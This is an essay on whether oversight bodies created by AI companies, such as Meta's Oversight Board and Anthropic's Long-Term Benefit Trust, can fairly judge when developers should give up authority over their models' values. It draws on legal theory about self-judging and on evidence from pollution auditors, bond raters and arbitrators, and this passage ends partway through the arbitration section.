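# Can oversight bodies created by AI companies judge when the companies' authority over AI values should end?

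## What would it mean for an AI company to hand over authority over its models' values?

AI companies decide how their models behave as well as what the models can do. When someone asks a chatbot for its opinion on abortion, or for a business plan for a tobacco company, the reply depends partly on rules and values the developer chose beforehand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a long document describing those choices, and each company makes the final decision about what its document says.

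Value authority is the power to decide which values and rules an AI model learns in training. Developers hold it today. Some people accept this only temporarily and expect an eventual handover, meaning a transfer of that power to a holder with a better claim to it, such as a public institution. Someone would have to judge when the time for a handover had come, and one candidate is an independent body that the company itself set up. Several such bodies exist, including Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors.

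### How a developer sets a model's values

An AI company starts shaping its models' values by writing a document. Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith with the model as its primary reader. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself "the final authority on our vision for Claude". OpenAI addresses its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly to people who might want to argue with it: employees, users, researchers and policymakers.

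The constitution's content directly shapes how Claude behaves, according to Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution* (2026). A podcast interview from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes the two stages of training in which this happens. In supervised learning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, a process scores the model's responses, and the model shifts towards the kind that scores well. So regardless of what is written in the constitution, whoever picks the examples and designs the scoring also makes decisions about the model's values.

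Training does not make a model behave entirely as the document describes. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, the older GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. OpenAI wrote and ran that test itself, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own shortfall. An outside institution that took over only the text would have no direct control over the behaviour that departs from it, which was more than a tenth of cases in this test.

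Usage rules are the third instrument. They bind customers, whereas the constitution and the Spec are aimed at the model. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest update tightened the rules on surveillance, election targeting and weapons software, and that from November 12, 2026 it also bars sustained, pointless cruelty towards Claude. Because such rules govern what people may do with a model, they are only marginally a form of authority over its values, though a company could use them to block in practice much of what a constitution permits.

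Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, for instance on cybersecurity requests or medical advice, and that it may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. These guidelines must be consistent with the constitution, but some specialised models do not fully fit it. Authority over values therefore includes control of the public text, the private guidance under it, and the training that turns both into behaviour, as well as the right to make amendments or exceptions.

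Authority over a model's values includes deciding how the model responds to questions about abortion. A developer could train it to give its own view when asked, to avoid the subject, or to lay out the arguments without giving a view. Askell and Carlsmith chose the last of these as Claude's default, following the example of professionals who deal with the public. Businesses that build on Claude can change some such defaults. The choice is defensible, and many people would make the same one, but no experiment shows that it is correct, and a company made it for everyone who uses the product.

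### Why a developer might hold this power only for now

Interim stewardship is the view that developers hold authority over their models' values provisionally, until a more legitimate holder can take over. The case for letting developers hold it at all begins with the fact that somebody must. As Askell and Carlsmith write, "once we decide to create Claude, even inaction is a kind of action." A developer that declined to shape its model's character would still release a model with a character, formed by accident from the training data.

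A second argument is that the developer has abilities most public institutions don't yet have. It can see patterns across many conversations and retrain a model when something goes wrong. In 2023 Anthropic observed that AI was advancing too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other industries with large effects on outsiders. The company also defends developing frontier AI as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to build it.

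Neither argument justifies the company's authority for long. Someone must choose a model's values, but it doesn't follow that the company must. The argument from capacity weakens as governments pass laws and regulators hire people who can read a training log. Anyone who defends a developer's authority on these grounds has already conceded that it should end when they no longer hold, and calling it interim stewardship doesn't make it temporary unless it has an end point.

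Critics add that good intentions will not be enough to sustain the arrangement in the meantime. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the California Law Review, grants that Anthropic's constitution contains real philosophical engagement but argues that companies keep voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient. It cites OpenAI, which it says insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised ads in January 2026. One company's reversal is weak evidence about authority over AI values in general, but the structural concern remains because a company that can rewrite its principles alone can also rewrite the principle that its power is temporary.

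Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) lists questions for Claude to weigh when someone tries to gain or use power: whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to meaningful checks such as courts and elections, and whether the actor works in the open. Anthropic's own authority over Claude's values gets mixed results on this test. Publishing the constitution counts for a good deal on openness, and building a popular product is a fair way to acquire influence. The company looks weakest on accountability, because a person who objects to Claude's default on abortion can do little more than complain or use another chatbot.

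Some people would say there is nothing to hand over, because a model is a product and its maker may design it as it likes within the law. A critique of Anthropic in Lawfare gives this view some support, arguing that the company's use of the word "constitution" borrows the symbolic authority of public law for what remains a corporate product. If that is right, the remedy might be ordinary regulation. Whether the objection holds depends on how much influence AI models will have. A default on political topics is a design decision in a little-used app, but in a system that a large part of the public consults every day it looks more like a rule of public life, which product law does not normally deal with.

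### What the companies write about their own authority

Askell and Carlsmith write that when Anthropic, a business customer and a user want different things from Claude on a question of safety, Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". The one outside influence they acknowledge on those processes is government regulation that the company must obey.

Anthropic also sets limits on its own authority. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If a faction inside the company bypassed its official processes, Claude would not be obliged to follow that faction's instructions. Anthropic also refers to internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and it hopes to make these easier for outsiders to trust. These limits constrain misuse of Anthropic's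 authority but do not transfer that authority to anyone else. Anthropic wrote them, trains Claude on them and can revise them.

The constitution is openly provisional, but neither kind of change it anticipates amounts to a handover. Anthropic expects to revise the text, parts of which it thinks may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". It also expects to loosen the restrictions on Claude as methods for checking an AI's judgment improve, and it commits to giving Claude more autonomy as trust grows. In the passages on safety and oversight, then, the model stands to gain authority over time, and no public institution appears as a successor. The commitments about revision are also loose. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to promise that it will at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and will say so publicly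 if it overrides either of them. That would be a small step, and every participant would still be inside the company.

OpenAI describes its role differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what is left. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. The Spec remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, which no developer or user can override.

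OpenAI leaves so much to users because it worries about its own power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained models to obey or disobey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI therefore wants the model to draft the tobacco business plan without first demanding an ethical justification. This reduces the number of moral questions the company answers, but the company still exercises authority over values when it decides which choices belong to users and that a lecture on tobacco would be a fault.

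Approval of the Spec is internal too. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024, but the public doesn't vote on the final version.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want people rather than machines to be in control, and a company could satisfy that while permanently keeping authority over its models' values. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, came closer to a promise to yield. In it, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity, and pledged to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building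 human-level general AI first. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would be yielding to another developer, and the Charter named nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether the trigger had been met.

### When, to whom, how much, and who decides

A handover raises four questions that people often run together.

The condition for a handover might be technical, such as reliable ways to check what values a model has actually acquired, or political, such as a statute that creates a competent agency. A national regulator, a legislature, an international body and a citizens' assembly would all have different claims to the authority, and choosing among them is harder for a product used worldwide. OpenAI's layers of rules suggest that a company need not hand over all of its authority. A public body could take over the rules that no user can override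 and leave tone and formatting to the company.

The last question is who acts as arbiter, deciding whether the conditions have been met. An arbiter is needed even if everyone agrees on the other three questions. Suppose a company and its critics agree that value authority should pass to a public agency once a competent one exists. A new agency opens. The company finds it understaffed and naive about the technology, the agency considers itself ready, and each has something to gain from its own answer. If the company is the arbiter, it may never find that the condition has been met, because a party with a stake in a question judges it poorly and may pass its bias on to any judge it picks. A government that named itself arbiter would also have a stake.

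### Four kinds of company-created body

In principle, an AI company could hand over authority over its models' values through a body that it creates but does not run. Four kinds of such bodies exist, and they would lead to a handover in different ways.

- Some rule on cases. Meta's Oversight Board, at work since 2020, reviews individual decisions about content on Meta's platforms.
- Some appoint directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four of the company's seven, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported.
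- A nonprofit parent stands above the business. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company.
- An advisory council gives advice that the company is free to ignore. OpenAI formed one in 2025, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

A body that decides cases could rule on a handover if someone gave it jurisdiction. A body that appoints directors could influence the decision only indirectly, by choosing the people who would make it. A nonprofit parent has more direct control over the business, while an advisory council could only make recommendations.

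Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are also both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This legal form gives directors room to favour the public over stockholders, and could plausibly allow them to give up authority over their models' values, but it does not appoint anyone to judge whether they should. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders, and gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

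None of the powers described above includes an explicit mandate to judge a handover. Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust covers the election of directors, notice of major corporate changes and a general duty to balance profit with the public interest, but does not mention model values. That account is a summary, and the binding terms are in the trust agreement and the corporate charter. Stokel-Walker notes that a safety committee within OpenAI's nonprofit has explicit authority to halt the release of a model. That authority does not change who writes the Model Spec. Anthropic does not even have a clear written rule for who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on that decision.

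## Why is a company a poor judge of its own authority, and does appointing someone else help?

When nobody has a mandate to judge a handover of authority, the decision stays with the company that would lose power. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this self-judging problem for centuries. There is also a risk that a company may pass its bias on to a judge it picks. That risk matters more for bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exist so that the company is not the only judge.

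### The rule and the reasons for it

Under the legal principle *nemo iudex in sua causa*, no one should be judge in their own cause. The English philosopher John Locke used this principle in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) to explain why people need government. Without one, he argued, everyone would be free to punish wrongs, and self-love would make them favour themselves and their friends. A man unjust enough to injure his brother "will scarce be so just as to condemn himself for it". Locke then used the same argument against absolute monarchs, who are only men and judge their own cases while nobody may question them.

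Locke thought people without a government lacked a settled law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a sentence. The same three things are missing when a company is supposed to hand over its authority over AI values. No agreed text sets out the conditions for a handover, nobody has the job of deciding whether they have been met, and nobody could make a company accept that decision without new legislation.

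James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that nobody may judge his own case because self-interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison treated bias as certain but corruption as only likely, so people can object to self-judging without accusing anyone of dishonesty. An executive may sincerely believe that no public agency is ready to take over decisions about a model's values, and may believe it partly because the opposite view would hurt the company. Esenberg's *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* traces the idea to Deuteronomy, where Moses tells judges to refuse gifts because a gift blinds "the eyes of the wise".

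Madison thought groups were even less fit than individuals to be both judge and party. When a legislature votes on a law about private debts, its members include both creditors and debtors, and the larger side wins. He also warned against relying on the people currently in charge: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Likewise, an AI company's present leaders may intend to give up authority over AI values one day, but their successors may be the ones who have to do it.

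The case for the rule rests on distrust as well as bias. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012) quotes Thomas Hobbes on this point. Hobbes argued that even a perfectly fair party should not judge its own dispute, because the other side has an equal claim to judge it. He also wrote that "no man can be obliged to trust" an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory. Even if a company correctly rules that a new agency is not ready, its critics cannot tell this ruling from a self-serving one, so the argument continues. An arbiter's job is largely to end such arguments, and even an honest company cannot do that.

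### When the rule gives way

Vermeule himself thinks the rule is a misleading half-truth. American public law often breaks it. Legislators in many states draw their own electoral districts, members of Congress vote on their own pay, and federal judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias. Many government agencies write rules, investigate breaches, bring the cases and then decide them. Vermeule thinks many of these arrangements are sensible. He asks anyone who invokes the rule to also consider whether the conflict of interest is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

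Sometimes every possible judge has a stake in the outcome. In 1816 Justice Joseph Story defended the US Supreme Court's power to overturn state courts on federal law by pointing out that someone must have the final say. If federal courts did not settle the limits of their own power, state courts would decide how far state power reached. A handover of authority over AI values has some of the same difficulty, because a government that stood to inherit that authority would also have a stake. But some stakes are larger than others. Vermeule ranks conflicts by how far they are from the core case, in which the judge is a named party to the dispute. Judges with money at stake are further out, followed by judges whose friends have money at stake, and then judges whose institution might gain a little power. A company ruling on its own handover is a core case, while a court or an auditor would be much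 further out.

Where people could avoid the conflict, Vermeule weighs impartiality against other goods. Of these, AI companies are most likely to claim expertise. The old precedent is Bonham's Case, from 1610, in which a chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without its licence. The college apparently kept part of the fines, and Chief Justice Coke objected that its officers were judges, ministers and parties at once. Yet in 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, reasoning that a ban would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

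An AI developer knows more about its models than anyone else. That knowledge helps in judging technical conditions for a handover, such as whether tests can reliably detect what values a model has acquired. It helps little in judging whether a public body is legitimate, and an expert can give evidence without having the deciding vote. Some expertise is hard to put into a report, as people who defend letting legislators draw their own districts argue. That is a good reason for an arbiter to employ people who have trained models, but a weak reason to let the developer decide.

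Vermeule's argument from independence supports the companies better. Each house of Congress judges the qualifications of its own members, because an outside body with that power could use it to control Congress. Similarly, a government that could end a company's value authority at any moment might use that threat to influence a model's political answers long before a formal handover. Letting the government of the day decide alone would therefore be unwise. But a third party could also guard against this danger, so the argument doesn't show that the company should decide.

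He also values what he calls institutional energy, the readiness to act. A president can pardon rebels at a critical moment while a legislature is still assembling. Speed is a fair reason to leave daily control of a model with its developer, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide on a handover, which is a rare and slow decision that the company has an interest in delaying. A lack of energy is more of a worry in the arbiter. Locke observed that people are too heated in their own cases and too "remiss" in other people's, and an arbiter with nothing at stake might never consider whether a handover is due.

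Finally, Vermeule accepts self-judging more readily where other checks limit the damage. Members of Congress can set their own pay because voters notice, and one delegate to the 1787 convention worried that they would set it too low. Each house can expel a member, but only by a two-thirds vote. An AI company faces weaker checks. Customers can leave and staff can resign, but no electorate can remove it. Vermeule's reasoning therefore gives little support for letting a developer judge when to hand over its own authority. It is a stronger argument against expecting to find a perfectly disinterested arbiter.

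### Who picks the judge?

Suppose the company accepts all this and agrees to let someone else decide. The difficulty then moves back a step, and keeps moving:

1. The company appoints the arbiter. It can find out what the candidates think, so its interest may enter through the choice.
2. To prevent this, a nominating committee appoints the arbiter. If the company picks the committee, it can pick people who will choose much as it would have chosen.
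3. A further body picks the committee, and someone has to pick that body.
4. The chain stops somewhere. It may stop at the company, at an outsider with interests of its own, or at a body that chooses its own successors.

A body that appoints its own members may still reflect the views of whoever chose the first ones, because people tend to appoint successors who resemble them. Madison also distrusted self-appointed authority in *The Federalist 51* (1788), because a power that answers to nobody might side with the public or against it, and the public would have no way to hold it to account.

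Vermeule cites a similar regress from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who pointed out that unless appeals go on for ever, somebody makes the final decision and is in effect ruling on their own view. Waldron's chain runs forward through appeals rather than backward through appointments, but everyone in either chain has an interest. A designer can still arrange for the chain of appointments to end with someone whose interest differs from the company's, or with several parties whose interests conflict. Madison reached much the same conclusion about political factions, arguing that since nobody can remove their causes, the remedy is to control their effects.

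Locke asked who should judge whether a ruler who holds power on trust has broken that trust. He answered that the people should, because whoever appoints a trustee may judge how far the trust extends. If the ruler refused to accept their judgment, Locke thought the only recourse left was an "appeal to heaven", by which he meant force. His answer only partly fits AI companies, because the public never appointed them and the users of a worldwide product have no procedure for ruling on anything together. But if a developer says its authority is provisional and held for others' benefit, those people have a better claim to judge that authority than anyone the developer selects.

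Locke also described a case that needs no judge, in which people grant power for a fixed time and it returns to them when the time is up. A company could similarly promise to give up its authority over AI values on a set date, which would avoid the regress. But there may be no competent successor by then, and making the date depend on circumstances would again require an arbiter.

### Ten honest candidates

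A company can shape the result through its choice of arbiter, without putting pressure on anyone. In an invented example, ten people are equally honest and well informed and differ only in patience. One would order a handover in year 1, another in year 2, and so on up to year 10. The company reads their past writing and appoints one of the three most patient. The arbiter receives no threats or favours and follows her conscience, but no order can come before year 8.

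If the arbiter were drawn from the ten by lot, the average date of the order would be year 5.5. If the company chooses among the three who would wait longest, the average is year 9, so selection alone delays the order by three and a half years. Year 9 might be the right date, since nothing in the example makes waiting a mistake. But the date now reflects what the company wanted, and an outsider who saw only an arbiter declining to act for eight years couldn't tell whether the company was right or had just picked someone who would wait.

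Suppose the arbiter also depends on the company for her budget, which it renews every two years. Any arbiter who has decided on a handover waits one budget round before ordering it, hoping to protect her staff, so every order comes two years later than it otherwise would.

| How the arbiter is chosen | Possible years | Average year | Average with budget pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot from all ten | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
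| By the company, from the three most patient | 8 to 10 | 9 | 11 |
| By lot, after the company and its critics each strike out three | 4 to 7 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Selection and dependence need different remedies. A guaranteed budget would remove only the two years of delay caused by dependence, and choosing members by lot would remove only the effect of selection. In the last row of the table, the critics strike out the three most patient candidates and the company strikes out the three least patient, which removes both extremes without requiring anyone to be neutral. The effect sizes in the table are made up, but experiments on auditors paid by the firms they inspect give some idea of how large the real effects are.

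Vermeule's account of American government also includes examples of both selection and dependence. Presidents can remove the members of certain independent agencies only for good cause, yet by the end of a first term a president typically controls these agencies' policies, partly by selecting members with predictable views. An example of dependence is from 2011, when Arizona's governor and state senate fired the head of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, on the governor's claim that the head favoured the other party. Open clashes like this are rare, but Vermeule thinks the possibility of one makes other commissions cautious.

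American law already disqualifies a judge whom a party to the case helped choose, at least in extreme cases. In Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal (2009), the case Esenberg examines, a coal company's chief executive had spent heavily to help elect a judge who would hear the company's appeal. The Supreme Court held that the judge had to step aside, without requiring proof that the judge had promised anything in return.

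### How courts rule against the governments that pay them

The best reply to all this is that governments create courts, appoint and pay the judges, and still lose cases in front of them. A body can therefore be independent of the party that designed and funds it. A founder can bind itself in advance, and may have good reasons to. In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, Feld and Voigt (2003) argue that rational politicians want independent courts because these make their promises credible. An investor is more likely to build a factory in a country where a judge can stop the government from seizing it.

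An AI company could want an independent arbiter for the same reason. A promise to give up value authority one day is easy to make, and regulators, employees and customers have little reason to believe it. The promise is more believable if the company gives someone else the power to require the handover. Feld and Voigt also point out that self-binding has a weakness because once politicians dislike the judges' decisions, they have a reason to take back the independence they granted. A company would face that temptation just when a handover became likely, perhaps years after the founders who made the promise had left, so the commitment's reliability would depend on how hard it was to undo.

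Courts have several such obstacles, starting with how judges are appointed. Madison wanted members of each branch of government to have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because a permanent post soon ends any feeling of dependence on whoever granted it. But a permanent post doesn't affect who is selected. The most patient of the ten candidates would still wait until year 10, even with a job for life. Selection in the federal courts is limited because a president and a Senate must agree on each judge, and different presidents fill different seats. Even so, Vermeule reports that the Supreme Court's decisions follow election results over the long run. A company could copy divided appointment by giving some seats to outsiders, but it would have to give up real control over those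 seats.

Tenure is easier for a company to copy. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 78* (1788), argued that temporary appointments would be fatal to judges' independence no matter who made them, because judges would try to please whoever could reappoint them. A company can give members of its oversight body one long, nonrenewable term and allow removal only for misconduct. Life tenure would be riskier in a private body, since a bad first choice could last for decades.

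Hamilton put money next, writing in *The Federalist 79* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." He thought the wording of the protection mattered a great deal, because some state constitutions had promised judges permanent salaries in vague terms and legislatures had in some instances found ways around them. The federal Constitution therefore has a precise rule that Congress may raise a sitting judge's pay but never cut it. A company could similarly protect an arbiter by paying a large sum into an irrevocable fund at the start. But if the fund held the company's own shares, the arbiter would lose money whenever a ruling hurt the share price.

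Enforcement is harder. Hamilton described the courts as having "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and as relying on the executive even to carry out their rulings. Officials generally obey judges anyway, and those who refuse may face opposition from voters, other officials and rival parties. Madison's design relies on this kind of rivalry by giving each branch its own powers and its own reasons to resist the others. A company usually has one management answering to one board, so an arbiter inside it has no natural ally. It would need outside enforcement, most obviously through a contract or trust that an ordinary court would uphold. That only helps if someone has both the legal right to sue and a reason to do so.

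Hamilton argued that legislators could not be the final judges of their own powers, because the people had granted those powers under a constitution that only the people could change. In a company, by contrast, the directors and stockholders whom an arbiter is supposed to restrain can normally also amend the charter. A company can make amendment difficult or require an outsider's consent, but only if it chooses to.

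A company's relationship with its arbiter also differs from a government's relationship with its courts in a way no charter can change. Governments and courts deal with each other in thousands of cases, and a government that ignores a ruling today will want people to obey another one tomorrow. Vermeule illustrates how repeated dealings keep people honest with a local tennis tournament, where players without a referee call the balls on their own side. Each has a reason to call fairly because the opponent can retaliate, but self-serving calls increase as the match goes on. An arbiter of the company's authority over AI values might make only one ruling that seriously hurts the company's interests, and by then the company would have little further use for the arbiter's goodwill.

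### Independence on paper and in practice

An oversight body's formal independence is what is written in charters, contracts and law. Its actual independence is shown by what it does when its sponsor disagrees with it. The sponsor is the company that creates, funds or first staffs the body. Researchers who study courts make the same distinction and have measured how closely the two kinds of independence correlate.

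Hayo and Voigt (2018), in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, compared courts' formal and actual independence across as many as 87 countries and, for a smaller group, over 61 years. They scored formal independence from constitutional provisions such as judges' term lengths, grounds for dismissal and salary protection, and took actual independence from an index that combines eight existing measures. Countries with stronger formal protections had somewhat more independent courts, but the link was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in formal independence went with a rise of only about 0.06 in actual independence, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, accounted for most of the relationship.

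In a sample of 57 countries, Feld and Voigt found that actual judicial independence was associated with faster economic growth, but formal independence was not. Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2015) confirmed the pattern with newer data. These findings don't transfer directly to AI oversight, because they concern economic growth rather than the values of AI models, and because constitutions leave out statutes and customs that also protect judges. They are still a good reason not to treat a well-drafted charter as proof of independence. A record of agreement doesn't prove that a body lacks independence either, because a body whose sponsor has never disagreed with it has had no chance to show actual independence.

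### Eight tests for a company-created judge

Each test below has a formal answer in the documents and an actual answer in what people did when the sponsor and the oversight body disagreed.

- Selection: who chooses the members, and does anyone with a different interest from the sponsor have a say?
- Tenure: how long do members serve, and who can remove them or refuse to reappoint them?
- Money: who sets the budget, and can the sponsor cut it after an unwelcome decision?
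- Mandate: does the body have the job of ruling on a handover, with conditions to apply and the right to open the question itself?
- Information: can it obtain training records and question staff without the sponsor's permission?
- Binding force: does the sponsor have a duty to obey, or only to listen?
- Amendment: who can change the body's rules? If the sponsor can do so alone, every other protection lasts only as long as the sponsor wants it to.
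- Enforcement: if the sponsor refuses to comply, who can compel it, and would they have a reason to try?

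## What happens elsewhere when a judge is paid or chosen by the party it judges?

Of the eight tests for a company-created judge, selection and money are the easiest to study, because auditors, credit rating agencies and arbitrators routinely work for the firms they judge. Researchers have measured how much this shifts their verdicts. Bodies that protect a set of values against an owner have been studied less systematically, but examples exist. Rupert Murdoch accepted one such body when he bought The Times and another when he bought The Wall Street Journal, and some Danish companies have answered to foundations for decades.

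### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons each year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

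The court anticipated the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. These rules did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

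In 2009 the researchers began a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
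- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney emissions, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

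The new system reduced such false reports by 80%, but auditors still reported too many plants as just below the particle limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so better firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement. The same firms in Gujarat were more or less truthful depending on who hired and paid them, which weakens any defense of an AI company's oversight body that relies on its members' good reputation.

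Plants audited under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits when the regulator was likely to act on them, which supports treating enforcement as a separate test.

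The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus, because every plant under the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money without changing their reports. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides weaker evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time.

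Gujarat later adopted part of the package. In 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as removing auditors' and regulators' discretion over who audits whom. The state also set a fixed audit fee. However, 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials still scrutinised the reports themselves and did not pay anyone to repeat measurements on site. The experiment therefore does not directly estimate how well Gujarat's reform works.

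The lesson about payment applies fairly well to AI companies, because an oversight body could also be paid from a common pool. Repeat measurement applies less well. An outside evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model follows its constitution, much as an engineer can measure chimney smoke twice, but no measurement can check a ruling that a public agency is legitimate enough to take over. Random assignment also applies less well, because it requires judges who could each work for any of several companies, and a body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust belongs to one company.

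### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

A bond rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, so it involves more judgment than a pollution reading. Until July 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

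Comparing S&P with Moody's helps rule out other explanations, because a general improvement in companies' finances should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, on bonds with higher expected fees or issuers with more to gain from a better rating. Nobody randomised the switch, but that pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

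The effect was also too small to see in any single rating. Researchers could detect it because they had ratings of many bonds and a second agency's opinion of each. An arbiter that made a single ruling would leave no comparable record.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same change. It argues that a company under contract with an agency may share private information with it. The study found that the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. If so, S&P's ratings may have risen partly because it knew more about the companies, although being paid by them could also have biased its ratings upward.

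A developer will probably show confidential training records more readily to a body it set up than to a stranger, which is a fair point in favour of company-created oversight. But investors can learn whether an optimistic bond rating was well informed, because the bond is eventually repaid or not. If an arbiter rules that no public agency is ready to take over authority for a model's values, no agency gets the chance to prove the ruling wrong.

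### Arbitrators who need both sides' approval

A company could also give up its sole right to choose the judge. American brokerage firms already do something like this. Nearly all of them require customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. In arbitration, a private decision-maker issues a binding award. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, sends each side the same random list of possible arbitrators. Each side strikes a limited number of names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case.

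Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how far each arbitrator tended to favour firms or customers, after allowing for the details of the cases. Arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50% more likely to be picked from the list than those who favoured customers. If both sides had known the candidates equally well, their strikes should have cancelled out.

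An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of the amount they claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. Firms with more experience of arbitration had a larger advantage in choosing arbitrators, and some brokerages reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to reject. The advantage shrank when a customer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

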